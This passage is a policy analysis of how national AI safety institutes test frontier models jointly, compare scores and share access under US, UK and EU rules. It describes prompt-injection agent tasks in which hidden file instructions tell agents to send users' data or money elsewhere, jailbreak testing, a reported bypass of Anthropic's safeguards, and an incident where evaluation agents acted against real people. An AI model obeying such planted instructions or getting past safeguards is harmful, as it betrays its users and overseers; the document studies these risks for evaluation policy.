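The dispute returned after trade talks collapsed in August. Trump claimed that Canada had refused to certify Gulfstream jets for ten years to protect its own manufacturer, Bombardier. None of the four models had held an American certificate for that long. Transport Canada did not directly answer a question about protectionism, but said it reviews all aircraft for compliance with its requirements and fitness for Canada's climate. On 7 September Trump said Bombardier could no longer sell aircraft in the United States. *Trump Threatens Bombardier Sales Ban* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the company would have to build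 its aircraft there to keep access to the market, a condition unrelated to their safety.

According to Boulton's personal newsletter, *Trump Threatens Canadian Jets, Nothing Lands* (2026), neither threat had led to an official order by 8 October. The certification system had therefore formally survived this dispute as well. But a threat can work without an order, because an aircraft maker may lose customers who fear they won't be able to fly its planes.

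The FAA's approvals have a legal basis, so a president cannot simply cancel them in a social media post. Recognition between AI safety institutes would be easier to withdraw, because a government could tell its institute to stop accepting a partner's results the same day. Institutes could make this more awkward by agreeing, as the United States and the EU did for aircraft, that any institute that suspends acceptance must give notice and written reasons. They could still act at once on a real danger.

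### The home authority's access and interest

The authority in a developer's home country usually has the best access to the product and the strongest interest in its success. The FAA could demand any document about MCAS from Boeing, and Boeing is one of America's largest exporters. CAISI is similarly close to the leading American AI developers, and its mandate includes American competitiveness. France's and Canada's institutes are in the same position with Mistral and Cohere, on a smaller scale.

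A foreign government should use the work of the institute that can learn most about a model, but should not rely on it alone. Even an institute with good access may not learn enough, as happened when the FAA's specialists had every right to learn about MCAS. A partner government should therefore ask what the home institute was allowed to see, what it examined, and how many people it assigned.

EASA could correct the FAA's mistake because Boeing needed EASA's approval to return the MAX to service in Europe, which gave Boeing a reason to answer its questions for 20 months. Most AI safety institutes cannot keep a model off the market, so a developer can refuse a foreign institute's questions and release the model anyway. Even an institute that could block a release would have to work much faster than EASA did, because developers replace models within months.

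## Whether two institutes testing the same AI model get the same answer

In the autumn of 2024, three AI safety institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics test. The model scored 89.9 per cent in Singapore's test, 94.8 in Britain's and 96.4 in America's. If all three institutes had set a threshold of 92 per cent, Singapore would have reached a different verdict from the other two.

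If country B uses country A's score, B needs to know that its own institute would have got about the same result. The score also has to be relevant still when B acts on it. The Network has run three joint exercises that help to show whether institutes get similar results. Newer models have long since overtaken the ones it tested, so the scores are now useful only for learning about testing methods.

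| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | Singapore, UK, US | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Two anonymous models in each half |
| Subject | Mathematics, reading, questions in many languages | Harmful requests; hacking | Fraud and data leaks by AI agents; hacking |
| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9 |
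| Who ran the models | Singapore, UK, US | Singapore and UK; Australia and Japan reran one language each | Singapore, UK, EU and Australia; France and South Korea ran variations |

The United States helped to analyse the hacking tests in the second exercise but took no part in the third.

### Prompts and marking programs

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first exercise, a pilot in which the three institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They used two different programs for running evaluations, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. They knew the mathematics and reading tests were probably too easy to separate good models from one another, but this did not matter much because they wanted to find out what happens when several institutes run the same test.

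On the mathematics test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean staff used the same examples. When the scores differed by more than five percentage points, the institutes exchanged code and read the transcripts together. They found that their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text differently and set different limits on the text's length. A model that reaches the limit before stating its answer gets no credit for its reasoning. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent.

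It is encouraging that the staff found and fixed the problem within weeks, but they could do so only because they had one another's code and full transcripts. A government that had received only the three percentages could not have told which one was wrong.

The institutes deliberately used different prompts on the reading test, which includes questions the passage doesn't answer in order to catch models that make answers up. The British institute gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and got a score of 73.3. The Singaporean institute added four examples and got 77.5. The American institute also gave no examples, but it spent extra time refining detailed instructions and had the model reason before answering. It got 82.7, more than nine points above the British score.

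None of these scores is a mistake. Britain's may be closer to what a casual user would see, and America's is closer to what the model can do. Fixing bugs cannot close a gap caused by differences in how the institutes elicit the model's capabilities. Even if both try hard to get the best out of a model, their scores may differ more when one has more time or better staff. The institutes have to agree beforehand on what they want to know and how much effort to spend finding out.

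The American institute also ran the third test, which used questions in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, the institute wrote the worked examples in English for every language, which may have caused part of the gap.

### Graders and translation

A model's reply to someone who asks for help with a crime is harder to mark than a mathematics answer, which a program can check against the right one. The second exercise had thousands of such replies, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The prompts covered violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property, and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and another AI model marked each reply as acceptable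 or unacceptable. People from the members' institutes who knew the languages then marked the replies too.

The AI marker disagreed with the human markers on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese replies, 15 per cent of the Telugu ones and 10.6 per cent of the Mandarin ones. In six of the ten languages, they disagreed more than 5 per cent of the time. They disagreed most often on replies in which the model began with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. One prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of hair belonging to a named man. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but explained what the test would require. The AI marker accepted the reply because of the warning, and the human marker rejected it.

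These errors are large compared with the differences the exercise was meant to detect. Human annotators judged one model's replies acceptable 85.1 per cent of the time on average and the other's 73.7 per cent, and results in other languages were generally within 10 to 15 per cent of those in English. A marker that gets one label in six or seven wrong could hide a gap of that size or create one. The human marks are also an imperfect reference, because annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

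Two institutes can also understand the same reply correctly and reach different verdicts. Canada's annotators judged the Cantonese replies by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to test misuse no longer did so under those standards. A common marking guide would have to specify whose law applies to remove this kind of disagreement.

The hacking half of the exercise was simpler to mark. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that Britain ran Mistral Large ten times on each of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a public test, in both English and Korean, for a total of 800 attempts. It also ran a French test with 13,000 prompts, again ten times each. The members had agreed on the prompts in advance and used Inspect to examine the results, so they avoided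 much of the reconciliation that the pilot had needed. But Britain ran both tests, so the results could not show whether another institute would have got the same scores.

The third exercise tested agents, whose tools added another possible source of error. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks per language involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the user's request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send the user's data or money to someone else. An agent passed if it refused the harmful request, or if it ignored the hidden instruction and continued the task.

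One model passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average across languages, and the other about 23 per cent. Two AI markers did worse on these long records than the earlier marker had on chat replies, although the tasks and models were different. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the two markers disagreed with human annotators about 23 and 28 per cent of the time on average. In one task, an agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, and the AI markers classified the request as harmless. The markers were usually more lenient than people, but stricter in Mandarin.

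The markers were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues point out that no Indian institute took part, although Telugu and Hindi are Indian languages. They do not claim that this caused the errors, but an institute whose staff cannot read a language well is less likely to notice them.

Translating the tools caused further trouble. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail, and the agent might look incompetent or even safe. On the tasks about sensitive information, one model's pass rate was eight percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. Canada's annotators concluded that the model was worse at using the tools needed to do harm in Farsi, rather than safer. The annotators expected models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved, so a government that relied on the score alone could draw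 the opposite of the right conclusion.

Two institutes can report different figures even for a simple percentage. Canada's part of the report gives one model's pass rate in English as 57 per cent, and France's gives it as 60. The difference may come from how each country treated tasks that could not be scored.

### Tools, randomness and limits

In the other half of the third exercise, three members (Britain, Australia and the European Union's AI Office) ran hacking tests on two open models, labelled E and F. The AI Office described its part in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (European Commission, 2025). The three members started from the same settings, with ten attempts at each task, and then changed one setting at a time. The exercise therefore provides more evidence about how settings affect a score than about how institutes differ.

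The choice of test mattered most. With one group of settings, Model E solved 67.5 per cent of the tasks in Intercode and 10.5 per cent of those in Cybench, which has professional-level challenges. Two institutes could therefore accurately report "hacking scores" for the same model, with one score more than six times the other.

Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected the models differently. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average score on Intercode by about 39 per cent. Model F's score hardly changed, probably because its other settings already limited the range of words it could choose. South Korea's institute varied the temperature in the fraud and data-leak tests and found no significant effect on a third model. An institute therefore cannot assume that a partner's temperature setting will suit a new model.

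Seah and colleagues attribute the fall to Model E in their detailed results, but to Model F in the summary of key findings. The British institute's summary also names Model F. Anyone who read only a summary would have adjusted the wrong model, which is a good reason to let partners see the results behind a report's conclusions.

The three members also varied how many tokens (words or pieces of words) an agent could use. Model E reached the limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81 per cent of its failed attempts at Cybench. Doubling the limit produced almost no extra successes, because the model mostly repeated itself. The members warned that a stronger model might use the extra tokens well. A limit that is high enough for one model could therefore make its successor look weaker than it is.

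Removing a tool affected the scores less than one might expect. When the agents lost their tool for running Python code, they found other ways to run the same code. This took more effort, and Model F's token use on Intercode rose 120-fold. An institute with a tight budget could easily have stopped the test before the agent finished and recorded a failure.

Some failures had little to do with the models. The testers found signs of technical faults, such as missing files or services that did not respond, in 13 per cent of Model E's failed attempts at Intercode and 40 per cent of Model F's. The instructions for one task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which directly caused four failures in ten attempts. Two institutes that share a faulty task may get the same score even though it is too low.

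Results also varied by chance. Model F had both successes and failures on 45 of Intercode's 79 tasks, and Model E did on 39. An institute that ran each task once could get a noticeably different result the next day. Repeating the tasks helped, although most of the improvement came in the first five attempts.

Adan and colleagues found no later exercise by the whole Network, but two members, Singapore and South Korea, have since tested agents together. In the third exercise, they had noticed that agents could mishandle private data even when nobody was attacking them. Their follow-up, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), used 12 routine office tasks, such as preparing for a new employee.

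### British and American tests before release

In 2024, Britain and the United States jointly tested new models before developers released them. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the two institutes were then called, examined a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and for the strength of its safeguards. They gave Anthropic their first findings before the release. A second report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covered OpenAI's o1 in the same three fields, but not its safeguards.

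Each institute ran its own tests, so the word "joint" is slightly misleading. In biology, the Americans used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, while the British chose not to publish their findings. In hacking, the Americans used Cybench, and the British used a set of tasks, some of which they had developed privately. The two institutes discussed methods and interpretation throughout. This arrangement covered more than either institute could have covered alone, but it was not designed to find out whether they would get the same score on the same test.

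The Sonnet report also describes its elicitation methods and their limits. Staff first ran trial versions on a separate set of tasks, read the results, and changed the prompts and tools where something had held the model back. They had tuned their agents for Anthropic's models, so small differences between those models' results and OpenAI's might not be meaningful. They expected users to find better techniques after the release than they had found in their limited time. They also said nobody should take the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit to release, which left that judgment to each government.

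### What the members have agreed

In February 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published eight areas of agreement in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that evaluators should decide what they want to learn before they start, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and state how uncertain the results are. Evaluators should also report each evaluation separately and check for faults, for example by reading transcripts. The pilot's three percentages would have been much less confusing with this information.

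The members also listed questions they had not settled, including how much of a test to disclose when the details could help an attacker, and how flexible a report template should be. The Paris signatories, who promised later in the year to publish findings in a standard format, will have to answer the second question.

In January 2026 the American institute, CAISI, released a draft guide to automated tests, NIST AI 800-2, and invited comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the guide is voluntary and covers choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. A companion NIST document, AI 800-3, used data from 22 models to work out better ways of calculating the uncertainty in a score.

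The Network's own guidance followed in July 2026 and refers readers to AI 800-2 for much of the detail. It addresses several problems from the joint exercises. It recommends that evaluators check an AI marker against human judgements on a sample of replies, and keep full records of every run, including the exact model version, hosting company, settings and code. It also recommends starting with small runs to catch faults, and comparing scores with published ones in case the host is serving a degraded copy of the model.

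The guidance also says that staff should tune their prompts on one set of tasks and report results from another that they have not looked at. If they adjust the prompts until the model does well on a set of tasks, the final score on those tasks will be too high. As a starting point, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score, with a few more set aside for early experiments.

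The guidance, however, covers only existing tests that a program or an AI model can mark, and mostly those that measure what a model can do. It leaves out tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, and tests of propensity (how a model tends to behave). It also omits assessments that need a specialist's judgement and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. It does not cover how to design a new test or interpret the results.

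These omissions include most of what worries governments. A test of whether a model can break into a company's network uses an agent, and a test of whether it will help make a weapon depends on its safeguards. The members had good reason to begin with simpler tests, where they already had experience and could agree. But two institutes could follow all the guidance and still have no common method for the tests governments most need to rely on.

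### When a gap is too large to be chance

Laboratories in other fields use proficiency tests to check whether their results agree. Several laboratories measure the same thing, and an organiser compares their results, allowing for each laboratory's stated uncertainty. Institutes could do this with a model they can all run.

Imagine that two institutes test the same model on hacking tasks. Each draws 200 tasks at random, independently of the other, from the same large pool. The first institute's score is 62 per cent and the second's is 50. One common measure of agreement is

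En = difference / √(U₁² + U₂²)

where U₁ and U₂ are the two laboratories' uncertainties. U is twice the standard error, which for a percentage score is √(p(1 − p)/n), with p the share of tasks solved and n the number of tasks. For the first institute, the standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38/200), or about 3.4 percentage points, so U₁ is about 6.9. For the second, U₂ is about 7.1. That gives

En = 12 / √(6.9² + 7.1²) ≈ 1.2

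A value above 1 means the gap is larger than the stated uncertainties can easily explain. In that case the results disagree, and the institutes should look for the reason, as the three institutes did in the pilot.

If each institute had used only 50 tasks, the uncertainties would double and En would fall to about 0.6. The 12-point gap would then go undetected, and both institutes might report that their methods agreed. They would need about 135 tasks each to detect that gap, and about 800 each to detect a gap of five points near the middle of the scale.

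The Network's advice on splitting tasks makes this harder. An institute that has 200 tasks and keeps a quarter for the final score reports a result based on 50. Under the guidance, an institute with a very large set can use a smaller share of it for tuning. Institutes that want to compare results therefore need large pools of tasks. Realistic hacking tasks are expensive to write, and the pools have to stay secret because developers could otherwise train on them. Running each task ten times does not solve the problem, because ten attempts at one task show little about how the model would do on a different one.

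The same formula applies to the pilot's figures if the margins in its report are one standard error, as they were in the British and American report on Claude. On the reading test, Britain's margin was 0.4 and America's 0.3, so En is 9.4 / √(0.8² + 0.6²), or 9.4. That gap is too large to be chance, but the different prompts can explain it. On the mathematics test, the British and American scores still differed by 1.6 points after debugging, which gives an En of almost exactly 1. Both institutes used the same questions, so chance in which questions were selected affected both scores alike, and the formula probably understates their disagreement. But a difference of 1.6 points would hardly ever matter to a government. Institutes should decide in advance how large a gap would change a decision, as well as how large a gap they can detect.

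En can also produce false alarms. Two institutes with equally good methods will get an En above 1 about one time in 20 by chance. If all ten members of the Network took part, there would be 45 pairs to compare, and about two would appear to disagree even if nothing was wrong. It would be sensible to repeat the test before accusing anyone of poor work.

Finally, institutes cannot tell from a high value which of them is right. A fuel laboratory whose result is far from everyone else's has probably made a mistake, but an AI institute with an unusually high score may be the best at elicitation. If its transcripts show that the model solved the tasks without finding the answers online or benefiting from a marking error, the other institutes should learn from it. Averaging scores of 62 and 50 per cent would then give 56 per cent, although the model has already achieved 62.

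### How long a result stays valid

METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it, and most of the tasks involve software. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported in November that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

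NATO's members normally review a standard every five years. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete kept growing on its current trend, it would increase about 100,000 times in that period, though five years is too far ahead for a serious forecast. Even between yearly reviews, the best models would go from completing tasks that take an hour to completing tasks that take more than a working day.

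If country A's institute found that a particular version of a model solved 18 of 50 tasks, that result remains accurate for the conditions tested, even after a better model comes out. But country B has to make decisions about the models that its hospitals and criminals are using now. The old score may also become a poor guide to the old model, because people find better prompts and give it better tools after the test. The developer may also change the model without changing its name.

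The British institute's hardest hacking test shows how quickly this can happen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never managed to take over the test's simulated company network. In December 2026 the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that two newer OpenAI models had done so without help in every run they completed. No model had beaten even the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until April. A partner that had planned its defences around the GPT-5.6 Sol result would have had to redo those plans.

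The test has also become less useful, because once a model succeeds every time, a better one cannot score higher. The British institute will need a harder network to tell them apart. Its report disclosed that nobody was defending the network, that the models' safeguards were off, and that a set-up mistake had given the models more access at the start than intended. Another institute that repeated the test without the mistake might get a lower score, but because the British institute published the mistake, the other would know of it as a possible cause.

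The best reply is that countries can recognise methods even when results expire quickly. A laboratory's accreditation, for example, lasts longer than any one product it tests. Similarly, B could recognise A's hacking tests for two years but treat each score as valid for only one version of a model and for perhaps three months. B would still avoid most of the testing, provided A kept producing new results.

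Methods also go out of date, though more slowly. Some practices, such as keeping full records and checking automatic marking against human marking, should last for years. But the Network moved from tests of school mathematics to tests of agents committing fraud in about eight months, and a year later it had still not finished its guidance on testing agents. An institute that was excellent at marking chat replies in early 2025 might have had little skill in testing agents that summer.

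Regular proficiency tests would show whether an institute was keeping up. The institutes could share an unchanged open model as a reference, but it would become less useful as newer models overtook it. The organisers could introduce a newer model every six months and run it alongside the old one to tell whether a change in an institute's scores came from the model or the institute. At METR's rate, the length of the tasks that the best models can complete would roughly triple between rounds.

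## Who may test a model, and what may be shared with allies

Two institutes can agree on every detail of a test and still be unable to run it, because the model belongs to a developer that answers to a government. Foreign institutes used to arrange access mostly with developers directly. In 2026 the US government began to influence who could use the most capable American models, and in what order.

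### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Most of the order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) is about defending American computer systems. Section 3, on new AI models, gave several departments 60 days to set up a secret testing process and a voluntary framework for developers.

The testing process is a classified set of benchmarks for models' cyber abilities. The departments also had to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model meets that threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and other officials. A model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would fall outside the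 definition.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. If a developer planned to give a covered model to a few electricity companies on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although some news reports describe them as the period before public release.

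Section 3 states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

The section does not mention allies. Agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". An allied institute could perhaps qualify as a trusted partner, although the stated purpose of partner access is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. The order also gives only a consulting role to NIST, which houses CAISI. CAISI, which represents the United States in the Network, therefore does not control the process that most affects its partners' access.

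### The June restrictions on foreign users

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any "foreign person" in the world. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that this included Anthropic's foreign employees. Read literally, the requirement also covered the staff of every allied AI safety institute. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, 18 days later.

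The disclaimer in the executive order did not prevent this, because it applies only to section 3 and the department relied on export control law. Lawyers disagree about whether that law covers a foreigner using a model on an American server, because the software never leaves the country. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority.

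The restrictions followed a test by researchers at Amazon rather than the government. The researchers reportedly found a way past the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about it. The Commerce Department sent its letter after about 24 hours of discussions. Rasser says it remains unclear whether anyone else had confirmed the finding, and Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

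A government can act on somebody else's warning without a recognition agreement, but in June the government lacked a procedure for checking the warning and choosing a proportionate response. Rasser wants Congress to create an agency for AI security reviews, with emergency powers and a path towards mutual recognition with allies. Allies could more easily rely on such an agency than on a secret letter, since they could read its rules and examine how it worked.

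Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cited a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of partners that could use their cyber models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and called participation voluntary. But the companies had just seen how quickly the government could use export controls, so they probably felt more pressure to comply with a request than they would have in May.

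### The unpublished framework

The departments finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. An official confirmed this two days later but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, while the framework was unclassified but not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

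On 4 August the White House discussed the framework with companies including those three, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. It applies only to closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reported that the White House would disclose the details only to participating companies, and that those at the meeting were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle them. No single agency was in charge. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, called the result a "soft compliance" system, because a company could hardly refuse once the White House had decided that its model threatened national security.

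CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. Allies therefore could not look up how long an American review should take, or whether a foreign institute could have access during the review.

Anyone can download an open model, so an institute can test one without Washington's permission. For allies, such tests are a partial substitute for access to closed models. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute that could test only open models would still learn a lot, but it would learn about the most serious new abilities months after the first attackers and defenders could use them.

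### Britain loses early access and gets it back

Leading developers had let the British institute test models before release since soon after its creation in 2023, but neither British law nor any treaty with the United States guaranteed this access.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, wrote that the company had never bypassed the British testers before. American testing organisations did get access, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic's choice led to worries about a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

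On 24 September, Politico offered an explanation, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold their new models back from the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. On 22 September, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Trump had met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations the same day.

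It is unclear when the White House first made its request. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the request prompted Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, which would place it at least three weeks before Politico's story. Anthropic's launch announcement supports this order of events. The company said that only certain American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners.

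The British government seems to have responded mainly in private. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied privately. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) says that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the report.

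The two newspaper reports were 17 days apart, but the British institute waited longer than that for Mythos 5.1. The reported reversal came 40 days after the model's launch, and pre-release testing would have begun before the launch. For part of this period, the institute could not have run all its usual tests even with access to the model. It had paused its most dangerous cyber evaluations after an incident in which its AI agents acted against real people, and it resumed most of its work only around 1 October (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

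By December the institute had some special access again. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports tests of two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off, an option ordinary customers do not have. This is good evidence that OpenAI was cooperating, but a test published on 1 December does not establish that the institute had either model before release. The institute said it expected to test other developers' models.

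### The American reasons for going first

A senior US official gave Politico two reasons for the request. The first was that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, which Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported. A model that can find unknown software flaws is useful to an attacker until someone fixes those flaws, and each additional organisation that holds the model is another place a spy could steal it from.

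This is a sensible reason for a short delay, but it is weaker for the British institute than for most foreign users. Britain and the United States run much of the same software, so British testers who found a flaw early could help American defenders. British hospitals and power companies also face the same attackers as American ones. When Politico published its story, American organisations had been using Mythos 5.1 for more than three weeks, so the White House was no longer just keeping the model inside the government while it checked its own networks.

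The official's other reason was that the developers are American companies, and that the White House had followed the same policy with every new frontier model. The companies' nationality explains why Washington could make the request, but it does not show that the delay made anyone safer. If the policy had applied to every new model, it is hard to explain why Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that the British institute missed. The official may have meant only the models released since the June order.

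Trade may have played some part, but no American official has said so on the record. The quick reversal suggests that the White House did not consider the British tests a serious danger. It also suggests that a close ally can regain access by lobbying, though Kenya, or even South Korea, might not succeed.

### What European law requires

The European Union has stronger powers to demand a test than any other government in the Network. Under its AI Act of 2024, a developer that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU has extra duties if the model poses "systemic risk". The law presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attacks on it, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

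The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the EU's scientific panel. The European Commission, of which the office is part, can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act allowed the Commission to enforce these rules from 2 August 2026.

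The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains in more detail how developers can comply with the law. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show that it complies in some other way. Signatories agree to test for four kinds of risk: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. They must try as hard to draw out the model's abilities as a realistic attacker would. They must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they have searched for evaluators and found none. They send the AI Office a report on the risks and tests by the time the model goes on the European market.

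A foreign institute's result can be used as evidence in this system. If Britain's institute tested a model before release, the developer could include the findings in its report to the AI Office, and the institute might also serve as the independent evaluator. A British warning could also lead the AI Office to demand documents and begin its own evaluation. But neither the Act nor the Code requires the office to treat a British score as equivalent to its own, and a good British score would not release the developer from its duties.

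The same Act goes further for AI systems in areas such as medical devices and machinery, where some products need approval from an outside body. The EU can agree to let another country's testing bodies do this work, much as it did in its 1998 treaty with the United States. EU legislators chose not to create a similar route for general-purpose models, which are the models that AI safety institutes mostly test.

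Had the EU been in Britain's position, these powers would have helped it only partly. They apply to models on the European market, and Anthropic had offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. If a developer sold a model in Europe but followed an American request to keep it from European testers, it would risk a large fine. If the Commerce Department instead forbade access under export control law, the developer might have to break American or European law, or leave the European market. The Commission might hesitate to force that choice, because if the developer left, European companies would lose the model.

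### Britain, Japan and CAISI

Most other members of the Network depend on developers' cooperation. Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate harm from AI and advise companies, but it sets no fines, and Japan's institute cannot order a developer to hand over a model. CAISI also works through agreements with developers. In May 2026 the US government announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said that its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing in updated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major models before and after release but did not require it to publish anything about the tests.

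| Body | How it gets a closed model | What its government can do about a dangerous one | Status of a foreign test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand access if the model is on the EU market | Restrict, withdraw or recall it; fine the developer | Evidence, or grounds to investigate |
| Britain's institute | Agreement with the developer | Warn the public and limit its own use; no general power to block a release | Advice to ministers |
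| Japan's institute | Cooperation from the developer | Investigate and advise the company | Advice to ministers |
| CAISI | Agreement with the developer | CAISI cannot block a release, but the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 | No published rule |

A government without power over AI developers can still act on a foreign test result by changing what others do. Butcher reported that, on the day after the reversal, Narayan was due to announce changes to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would tighten critical infrastructure companies' duty to report AI-related breaches. The government also planned more help for businesses facing attacks that use AI. If the American institute warned that a new model could break into a certain kind of network, British officials could tell hospitals to disconnect those networks the same afternoon.

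### Sharing results when the details are dangerous

Country A's institute found that a model completed 18 of 50 break-in tasks. Country B wants to know as much as possible about the test, but the complete record contains working instructions for attacking a network. Country A can choose how much of the record to share.

Ally A could share only its method with ally B: the number of attempts, tools, scoring rules, staff hours and model version. B could then judge whether A had tried hard enough, and repeat the test with its own tasks. NATO similarly separates its standards from their classified supplements. B learns nothing about the model from the method alone, so sharing it is most useful when B has access to the model and enough staff to test it.

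In a summary, A would tell B what it found. A might report the score, or only that the model completed between 15 and 20 tasks, along with the kinds of network it broke into. The British institute's December report, for example, gave how often each model had succeeded and under what conditions. A government can prepare its defences from those facts without knowing each step of the attack. But it has to trust that the institute's runs were sound, and the Paris signatories' exemption for sensitive findings would allow even a summary to omit the most important part.

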